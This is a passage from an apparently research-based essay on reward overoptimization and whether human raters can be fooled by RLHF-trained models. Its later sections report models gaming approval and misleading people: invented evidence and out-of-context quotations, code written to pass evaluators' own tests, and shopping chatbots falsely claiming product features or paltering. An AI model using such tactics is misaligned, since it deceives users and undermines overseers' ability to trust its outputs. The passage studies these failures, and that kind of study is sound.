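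Memory protects a rater from a trick only after the rater notices it. Suppose a rater has probability p of spotting a trick each time it appears, and never falls for it again after that. On average, the trick succeeds (1 − p)/p times before the rater spots it. If p is one in five, it succeeds 4 times, but if p is one in a thousand, it succeeds 999 times. A Go player learns of a mistake when the opponent captures the stones, but a rater who approves a wrong answer may never find out, so p could be tiny even for someone with an excellent memory.

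The Go results are mixed on whether an exploit found against one judge will work on another. Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, but *Human games* describes the adversary as transferring poorly between versions of KataGo. When Wang played the adversary, it planned its moves as if he were a version of KataGo that barely looks ahead, so his win over it is not a fair test of transfer to people.

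### Epistemic vigilance

The argument from Go is about what an attacker cannot do to a person, but research in psychology suggests that people also defend themselves. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They argued that believing everything would have been an evolutionary disadvantage, because speakers sometimes gain by misleading. Since people still communicate constantly, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

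Some of these mechanisms assess the speaker's competence and intentions, and others assess the message itself. Understanding a claim brings related beliefs to mind, and if the claim contradicts them, the listener has a reason to doubt either the speaker or the old belief. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* calls this comparison with existing beliefs plausibility checking, and says people are more likely to reject a claim the more it conflicts with what they already believe. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses the same idea to explain why people in advice experiments give too little weight to what others tell them.

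If people judge AI outputs this way, their plausibility checks undermine the premise that an optimizer can raise approval by moving toward unfamiliar outputs. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, quality falls after its peak only if the proxy overrates outputs it has little information about. People who distrust unfamiliar claims would underrate such outputs instead.

Sperber and colleagues review evidence that vigilance begins early. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe to be false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Well-known experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show instead that people automatically accept what they are told and reject it only afterward. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When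 the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false statements as true. But other psychologists did not find automatic acceptance when they used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father."

That defense of vigilance makes it harder to apply the theory to paid raters. Sperber and colleagues explain Gilbert's result by arguing that vigilance takes mental effort, which people minimize when the information is irrelevant to them. A rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question is in much the same position as someone learning what a Monishna is. *In Trust We Trust* adds that vigilance rises with the stakes, particularly if the speaker might gain from misleading the listener. A user deciding whether to follow medical advice has more at stake than a rater, but may not suspect that a chatbot has anything to gain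 from misleading them.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* he describes them as "largely immune to mass persuasion" and concludes that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail. If professional persuaders with large budgets can barely change people's opinions, an AI optimized for approval might not do much better.

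Mercier told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that our ancestors were probably more like chimpanzees, which generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. In his account, vigilance let people accept far more information from others, because they could reject the harmful part. He thinks it is a mistake to see the evolution of communication as an arms race between liars and their victims, because that assumes our ancestors began gullible and became more skeptical.

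Some skeptics of AI persuasion suppose that evolution also improved persuaders, in which case an AI may have little room to surpass the best human ones. This idea gets some support from a proposal by the linguist Anne Reboul, cited in *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy*, that implicit communication may have evolved to make manipulation easier. People examine a conclusion less carefully when they feel they have reached it themselves. But this also suggests a gap in vigilance that an optimizer could exploit. Human persuaders practiced on a limited number of people and risked their reputations if they failed, whereas a policy can learn from millions of ratings.

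The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people now face strangers and marketing experts their ancestors never encountered, much as they face snack foods engineered to be irresistible. Mercier agreed there is a mismatch but thought it was modest. He suggested that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only around 10% despite constant temptation. He thinks the more common failure is rejecting accurate information, as when people hear the case for vaccination and don't believe it.

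### Criticisms of Mercier's reading

The *Book Review* of Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are less gullible than many writers suppose, but does not conclude that deception rarely works. Failed propaganda campaigns reveal little about deception aimed at particular people. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor with a lost wallet. He explains that helping seemed reasonable once he had accepted the story, and calling the man a fraud would have been awkward. The reviewer thinks this shows how easily deceivers can exploit ordinary social rules. Vigilance may also encourage more elaborate deception, as when competing shamans develop more impressive performances to convince skeptical onlookers of their powers.

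Mercier's explanation of why mass persuasion fails also limits what that failure implies about chatbots. He told 80,000 Hours that people are stubborn toward mass media partly because they can't exchange arguments with whoever is trying to convince them. They change their minds more readily in conversation, and a chatbot can converse. In laboratory studies he described, people with a strong but wrong intuition about a logic problem changed their answer quite easily when they heard a good argument. Those arguments were correct, so the studies don't show how people respond to an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer.

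A more basic difficulty is that Mercier's evidence concerns attempts to change what people believe, but a policy can earn a higher rating without changing anyone's mind. Traditions of Conflict points out that people are credulous toward claims that fit their existing views. Vigilance may therefore block strange outputs, but checking whether an answer is plausible offers little protection when it repeats the rater's own mistake.

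Listeners' vigilance may also contribute less to reliable communication than its proponents believe. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2013) argued in *The Evolution of Testimony* that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, and that listeners filter out only some of the lies. He drew on research showing that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behavior, even when the liars are three years old, a weakness that Sperber and colleagues also acknowledge. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers' honesty is itself largely an effect of listeners' vigilance.

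If Michaelian is right, people usually succeed in judging what they hear only because most speakers are honest, and optimizing for approval does not select for honesty as such. If Sperber is right, raters can push a policy toward honesty, but only by penalizing the falsehoods they catch, and the ones they miss still earn approval. *Epistemic Vigilance* also concedes that the mechanisms it describes are not suited to filtering information that spreads across whole populations, and that several of its assumptions are speculative.

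### Predictions

If people differ from reward models as much as this view holds, experiments should give different results from those the opposing view predicts. The predictions depend on different human traits, so one could be wrong while the others are right.

If this view is right, the gap between approval and independently measured quality should open slightly and then stop growing as developers optimize harder against human judgment. People who are vigilant and able to refuse would not approve the most extreme outputs. If people instead fail the way reward models do, approval should keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

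If this view is right, a trick that at first raises ratings should lose its effect as the same people see it repeatedly, even if nobody retrains them or changes their instructions. If their errors are instead as stable as a frozen network's, the trick should keep working equally well.

A policy optimized against one group of raters should lose most of its undeserved approval when a different group judges the same outputs. If the raters' errors are widely shared, though, the new group should overrate those outputs by about as much.

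## The view that regular fresh feedback keeps exploitation small

Some people expect human judgment to fail on the worst outputs an optimizer could find, and others expect it to hold up. A third position is that the judge never has to face most of those outputs. A policy produces only a tiny part of what it could write, and a developer needs sound judgments only on that part. If people judge fresh outputs from the policy often enough, they will see each new trick soon after the policy starts using it, and the next round of training will remove it.

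### Sound judgment only where the policy is

The argument that regular fresh feedback keeps exploitation small came up in a debate over whether AI safety methods can rely on machine-learning systems that are easy to attack. KataGo's defeats had persuaded some researchers that even superhuman systems remain exploitable. If so, a reward model would be exploitable too, and a policy trained against it would learn to exploit its errors.

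A defender of ordinary training from human feedback answered that a reward model only needs to have "captured our local preferences about the actual current policy distribution sufficiently well." It will still fail on some other inputs, but "each human update lets you optimize a bit more against the reward model." On this account, a reward model that is easy to fool increases the number of labels the developer needs but does not ruin the result, and that number had been falling as models grew.

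The main reply was that fresh feedback could require an enormous number of extra labels. If a few corrections teach a reward model that padding is bad in general, the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of tricks for exploiting the model. If the model needs a separate correction for almost every bad output, the number of labels could grow exponentially, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people grade everything. The critic compared this to adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on the attacks that succeed. This makes models harder to fool but leaves them vulnerable, and the critic saw no reason for rounds of human feedback to do better.

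The defender thought the method's commercial popularity showed that labels were affordable. The critic expected this to change. Training on human feedback has been quick so far because it has mostly brought out abilities that a language model already had from reading text. Teaching a model to do something no person can do would take far more training, and people might not supply fresh labels fast enough. The defender replied that a model probably has to be smarter than people to predict their writing really well, so bringing out existing abilities might be enough even for superhuman work.

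They also disagreed about the harm from errors that people catch late. The defender thought that a policy that exploits its reward model is merely less useful, and that companies have every incentive to fix it. The critic worried that a single round of mistaken reward could teach the policy a habit of fooling the judge, and that later corrections might teach it to hide that habit. The critic suggested that after each batch of labels, developers return the policy to its last checkpoint and repeat the round with the corrected reward model. This would use more labels, but the final policy would never have been rewarded for a trick that people caught.

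### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated feedback would help if their law for reinforcement learning held in every round. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL distance, in k equal rounds, and the developer trains a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and adds this much to the gold score:

(d/k)(a − b log(d/k))

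Because log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds together give

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term, b·d·log k, is the whole benefit of stopping for feedback. It offsets the erosion that b measures, which the researchers attribute mostly to extremal effects. Fresh feedback leaves the a term unchanged, so it does not reduce regressional effects, the ordinary tendency to pick outputs whose errors happen to be favorable.

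With the invented coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning (a = 0.8 and b = 0.4), the gold score in a single round peaks at 1.09, when d ≈ 2.7. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps optimizing until d = 6.

| Rounds k | Distance per round | KL per round (nats) | Gain from feedback | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.33 | 3.83 |
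| 16 | 0.375 | 0.14 | 6.65 | 7.15 |

A single long round ends with less than half of its peak score. Four rounds covering the same total distance never reach the point where quality starts to fall, because each stops at a distance of 1.5.

The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based this on their finding that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grows roughly linearly. The formula also assumes that rounds are not too short. Because the law has an infinite slope at zero, the formula predicts ever larger gains from ever shorter rounds, and it must fail below some minimum distance. Rounds of 0.14 nats may already be too short.

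The most generous assumption is that a and b stay constant. If every round stops at its own peak, each raises the gold score by 1.09 standard deviations, and sixteen rounds raise it by 17.4. Real tasks run out of room for improvement well before that. Gao and colleagues left it to later work to test how far their assumptions hold.

### Experiments with repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of its answers. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against this proxy for 6,000 PPO steps.

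The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the policy had moved about 200 nats, while after four rounds it stayed positive at those distances. Reward models trained on the labels from every round did better than those trained only on the newest. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method tested.

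One result conflicts with the formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. Policies trained that way overoptimized early and did not recover, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable method. This supports the critic's advice to undo a round that went wrong, but a policy that keeps restarting does not accumulate distance as the formula requires. However, the runs went well past the peak in the early rounds, so they do not show that continuing fails when a developer stops in time.

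Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used shorter rounds and richer feedback. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing an assessment of each sampled output and giving it a score. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scores.

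When the researchers never corrected the proxy, the policies achieved 8% of that improvement on stories and 39% on research plans before quality fell. Regularly fine-tuning the proxy on new assessments raised the share to about 80% on stories, using up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and to 100% on research plans, using 10 times fewer. Rewriting the proxy's instructions took fewer resources but achieved at most about 35%, almost all of it in the first round. In those runs, the researchers used most of the expert's time to check whether quality had started to fall and to choose between proxies.

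When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written reasons, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current outputs, but that agreement collapsed as soon as the policy changed. A reward model therefore has to stay accurate as the policy changes, until people next check it. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the labels as well as on how often they arrive.

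The best evidence from real people comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta report on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 successive versions, trained mainly on the preferences of paid annotators. The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch, 57% on October's and 56% on November's. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, no better than chance. Retraining on each new batch restored the lost accuracy, as the local argument predicts.

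Version 12 went too far in a single round. The reward model for user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%, while the reward model for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. Feedback from people thus revealed the error and kept it small. But Meta's goal was to get people to use the chatbots more, and meeting that goal may still produce conversations that users would not endorse on reflection.

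Fresh labels can fail to keep exploitation small even if every label is correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy can steer its next reward model into repeating the previous one's errors, because the policy produces the data that model is trained on. In the paper's simulation, the reward model was a small network trained on the policy's 50 most recent outputs, each labeled with its exact true quality. The policy approached the best possible output and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one often helped considerably.

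The proposed remedy lowers the reward for outputs that the next labels are likely to mark down. The practical version estimates this from how the reward model's predictions changed at the last update, since a fall suggests an output was overrated. On a test of truthfulness, policies trained this way won 55% of decided comparisons against policies from ordinary repeated training, and 63% when the method had direct access to the simulated rater's preferences. This protects against errors in how the reward model learns from its labels, but those errors are still defined by the labels.

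### When raters repeat the same error

The formula and the simulated experiments treat the labels as the truth. With human raters, new labels move the trained reward T toward the human rating H but do not change the gap between H and true quality Q.

Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways. The reward model scores padded answers 3 points too high, but people recognize this error when they see such an answer. People themselves score confident answers that contain a false claim 4 points too high, and the reward model has learned this error from them.

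| Answer | True quality Q | Human rating H | Reward T at the start | T after round 1 | T after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Confident but false | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In round 1 the policy learns to pad its answers because the reward model scores padded answers 7. People rate them 4, so the developer corrects the reward model. In round 2 the policy switches to confident falsehoods, which the reward model scores 6. People also rate them 6, so the developer finds no error to correct. Every later round gives the same result. Collecting ten times as many labels, or collecting them every hour, would not change any number in the last column.

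Fresh feedback even made the answers worse here. When people corrected the padding, true quality fell from 4 to 2 while their ratings rose from 4 to 6. A developer watching the ratings, or the agreement between the ratings and the reward model, would conclude that round 2 had succeeded.

This does not happen with every rater error. If people overrated the false answer by only 2 points, they would rate it 4, and the policy would settle on the plain answer. Repeated feedback leads the policy to a poor output when raters share an error large enough that they rate that output above the best good one, which here means an error of more than 3 points.

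The local argument applies to people in one respect, since they also need to be right only about what the policy currently produces, and a weakness it never reaches does no harm. But while people can correct a reward model's mistakes, their ratings reinforce their own mistakes, so outputs that exploit them become more common. Unless the raters learn between rounds, stopping this requires a check that does not depend on their judgment. More rounds also let a policy change more before its reward-model score stops being useful, which gives it more opportunity to reach such an error.

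The defender of repeated feedback conceded from the start that the method requires that "humans are adversarially robust to the AI," and called this "a pretty different problem." It is different from making reward models robust, but it is the problem that matters when the proxy is a person, and fresh labels from the same people do not solve it.

### Turner's alternative to searching for high grades

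Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should avoid designs in which an AI's own goal is to find the plan that some judge would grade highest, instead of trying to make the judge hard to fool. Such an AI is looking for plans that fool the judge, whether or not anyone intended it to. Turner expects no judge, human or artificial, to withstand that search once the AI is capable enough.

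He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. He imagines two versions of the son, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second son notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. He starts spending time there instead of studying. The first son has no reason to exploit the crush, because fooling his mother would not get any work done.

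One reply is that the judge can improve along with the AI, which repeated feedback is meant to ensure, and that judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. Turner answers that judging is no longer easier when the planner knows how the judge works and designs the plan to mislead it. Another suggestion is to search less hard, for example by picking at random among all plans above a passing grade. Turner doubts that this is safe either, since many of the plans that pass might be bad.

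Turner objects to what the finished AI aims for, and he accepts using grades to teach an AI to care about the work itself. The most important reply for human feedback is that training on grades still favors whatever the graders overrate. The simulated robot hand learned to only appear to grasp the object because that earned approval, though it had no wish to please anyone. Turner's argument does not explain how to produce an AI that cares about the work from ratings that sometimes reward one that seeks high ratings. If developers could do this, the raters' mistakes would still distort what the AI learned, but the AI would have no reason of its own to look for more of them.

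## Whether training on rater approval has been shown to fool raters

If training can exploit an error that raters share, an experiment should be able to detect it. After training, real people would approve more of the policy's outputs, but the outputs would be no more correct, and the extra approvals would go to incorrect outputs. Researchers need tasks with known answers to check this.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the best-known experiment of its kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Another team later found serious faults in how Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained their models. The measurements on people are still valid, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first seemed.

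### The 2024 experiments

Wen and colleagues separated the three quantities in the identity: whether an output is correct (Q), whether a person with limited time judges it correct (H), and the reward used in training (T). They chose two tasks where they could check correctness independently.

One task was answering questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task was solving programming problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests for that problem, which run the program on set inputs and check the results. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

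The researchers used three training rewards:

- **General reward for questions.** A reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.
- **Task-specific reward for questions.** A reward model learned to imitate people's earlier verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had judged programs mostly by writing simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

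All three are surrogates, so the policies were never trained on judgments from the people who later evaluated them. The policies were two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder for writing programs, both trained with PPO.

They then hired 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced each output. They earned more for correct verdicts.

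Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. If correctness stayed exactly the same, we can split the extra approval into w, the increase in wrong outputs approved, and c, the increase in correct outputs approved, both per 100 outputs. Approval then rises by w + c, and the evaluators' error rate rises by w − c, because approving a correct output removes an error.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | w | c |
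|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8 | 1 |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 11 | −5 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14 | 0 |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, which is evaluator exploitation. With the task-specific reward, evaluators even approved fewer correct answers than before. The false positive rates show the same pattern. They cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong outputs on the same questions.

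Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, but the freelancers had only three, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a choice between two answers. Afterward they were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The students could check more, and their false positive rate was lower, but it still rose by 18.3 percentage points.

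Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators put in about as much effort both times. The freelancers used their full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the freelancers under the two rewards and for 90% of the students, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten students, though, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Models trained directly on correctness became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning in general.

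The human study measured approval and quality at only two points, before and after training. Approval rose while quality stayed flat. Two points cannot reveal a peak followed by a decline, so the study cannot show whether optimizing against a human evaluator produces the same curve as optimizing against a reward model.

### How the wrong outputs misled people

Before training, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers by citing irrelevant evidence or by switching from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. It also took real passages out of context, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them against the story.

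Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. For a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, it produced a long quotation with named researchers and dollar figures. One evaluator agreed with the answer because of the statistics.

Programs written after training were better at passing the kind of test a person would write. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests for that problem but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The program from after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluators' tests were not used in training, so the policy had learned something general about how people check programs, not just how to pass two particular tests.

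The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on testing instead, which was the check the trained model had learned to pass. They also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

The researchers tried to catch such outputs with a check that does not depend on human judgment: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. Such a probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger.

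### What the re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the claim that these results came from ordinary training. An earlier version appeared on a forum in December 2025. The researchers had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback, and began by running the original question-answering code with the general reward. As in the original experiment, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

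But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues traced this to two problems in the code.

The policy received only the opening of each story because the code limited its input to about 480 tokens. As a check, GPT-4o received both the full and shortened versions and judged whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. It judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o could correctly answer 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions from the full stories, so its judgments are probably reasonably reliable.

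The reward model scored each argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, without access to the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so almost the only way to increase the reward was to make the argument sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take inputs that long. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer, and wrote new prompts that counted a quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word. Reward now rose together with accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

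These changes did more than repair the two faults. For example, checking quotations directly counters invented evidence, one of the main ways the original model had misled people. To separate the effects, the team ran the new policy model and prompts but again cut the story short and hid it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose.

The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly. It does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup, because accuracy stopped falling while the text was still missing. Either the older model or the older prompts must have contributed to the fall. The team lacked the resources to find out which, as a run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. This result does not fully fit the team's summary, which attributes the problem entirely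 to the missing text.

They examined the programming code without training new models. The code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would also be harder for people to read. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model had never received the stories either, even during its training on people's verdicts.

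They also did not repeat the human study. They reasoned that a policy generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. But they counted the reward model as exploited only if reward rose while accuracy fell, and the original human study found that people can be misled even when accuracy stays flat. Accuracy also stayed flat in the run with shortened stories, and nobody tested whether its arguments had become more convincing to people.

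The same question remains open for the fully corrected model, which still got 28% of its answers wrong. If its wrong answers became as convincing as in the original experiment, the false positive rate would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%, and each error would be harder to catch. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24% to about 20%, because there would be far fewer wrong answers.

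### The original team's reply and what survives

The original researchers stood by their main claim, saying they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They said the reward models' flaws were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed human supervision. In their view, a judge without the document was realistic because real raters do not have time to check a long one. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

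They also called the study a "model organism," an artificial system that researchers build to display a problem so they can study it. They accepted that people could disagree about the boundary between unintended and intended deception.

The point about raters has some merit, since the freelancers could not have read most of a passage in three minutes. But a rater who can search the text for a quotation still has more information than a reward model without the text. Chandna and colleagues note that earlier studies with judges who could not read the whole story gave them other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool for verifying quotations. The reply is weaker on the policy's shortened inputs, because hiding the story from the policy prevents it from learning to answer correctly and does not imitate any weakness in human supervision. The original paper also presented its training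 as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

The criticism does not invalidate the verdicts of the 45 evaluators. The faults in the code help explain why the policy produced misleading outputs, but those outputs did mislead people who were trying to judge them correctly. The policy learned its methods from a stand-in for human judges, and they worked on people it had never interacted with. This is evidence against the hope that tricks learned from a reward model will generally fail on human judges.

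The 24-point rise in false positives does not show how large the effect is in ordinary training, because it comes from a setup where the policy could do little to raise its reward except become more persuasive. When the policy could find the answer and the reward model could check it, training mostly improved the answers. The programming setup was more realistic, because the policy received the full description for most problems and the reward resembled how the students tested programs. However, that result still rests on ten evaluators and a hand-designed reward.

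The flawed experiment may instead be informative about cases where neither the policy nor its judge can work out the right answer. Developers would normally try to avoid training on such questions, but this may become harder as they train models on work that people cannot check.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on user signals has already done so in deployed products. There is also evidence from paid raters that does not depend on the disputed code. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that flattered the user's opinion over a correct one. This shows that human preference data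 contain a shared error that a reward model can learn, but not how much further approval diverges from correctness when a policy is optimized against that model.

### When people notice the failure

In other experiments, people did notice when optimization went too far. Human judges in both the 2020 summarization project and AlpacaFarm marked down outputs that had been overoptimized against the reward model.

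A likely reason is that a reward model makes many of its errors on text unlike its training data, and people don't share those errors. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small reward model agreed with a larger model, which they used as the standard of quality, about which of two responses was better. In one run, the two models agreed 76% of the time when every token in a response was reasonably likely given the reward model's training data, but only 58% of the time when a response contained an unlikely token. Two other runs gave similar results. Responses with unlikely tokens became more common as training went on.

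Their remedy, behavior-supported policy optimization, assigns the lowest possible value to any token that is very unlikely given the reward model's training data. The policy can still move far from its starting point, but only by producing text that the reward model has some basis for scoring.

The paper also reports that "human evaluation" of an ordinary PPO policy improved after 79 training steps and declined severely by step 158. The evaluator was GPT-4o imitating people, so this is not evidence about human raters. The decline was also small. The policy's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, rose from 1178 to 1182 and then fell to 1164. The later version won 47% of comparisons with the earlier one. With a few hundred test questions, chance alone could produce a gap that small.

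The experiments with real people suggest that human judges resist many exploits that work on a reward model. A person who reads the output acts as a second judge, with different weaknesses from the reward model's.

An experiment that measures only ratings cannot reveal the exploits that people miss. Suppose training introduces a flaw that people notice into 30% of outputs, lowering both quality and rating by 2 points, and a flaw that they miss into another 20%, lowering quality by 2 points but raising the rating by 2. The average rating falls by 0.2 points, so the researchers report overoptimization, but average quality has fallen by 1 point. If the percentages were swapped, quality would fall by the same amount, but the average rating would rise by 0.2 points and the researchers would report success.

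Published cases of falling ratings are a biased sample because they leave out any failures that looked like improvements. Better reward models should make noticeable failures rarer, so a growing share of the remaining failures will be ones that people approve of.

Differences between the tasks may also explain why people caught the failure in one experiment and missed it in another. A rater can read a whole Reddit post before judging its summary, whereas Wen and colleagues' freelancers had to judge an argument about a story they had no time to finish.

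### Experiments with simulated shoppers

Some striking evidence of approval rising while quality falls comes from simulated people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots to satisfy a simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the customer had to ask about them.

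The researchers scored the purchase separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A product with the feature scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest product with the feature. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell, eventually below zero, which meant that on average the customer would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

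In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affected the chatbots' honesty. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for its truth. When a product lacked the required feature, the Llama 3 chatbot claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterward. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

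The researchers also compared what the chatbot told customers with the probability it gave when asked directly whether the feature was present. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the chatbot claimed the feature. An index near 0 means that its claims depended closely on its own estimate, and an index near 1 means that they were almost unrelated to it. Training raised the index by 0.285. The chatbot had not become much more confused about the products, but its claims had come to depend less on what it would have answered if asked directly.

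Training also made some kinds of misleading statement more harmful. The worst was paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead, such as praising a vacuum cleaner's price while leaving out that nobody knows whether it has the required filter. Paltering lowered the purchase score by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterward, when it lowered the score more than an unsupported claim did.

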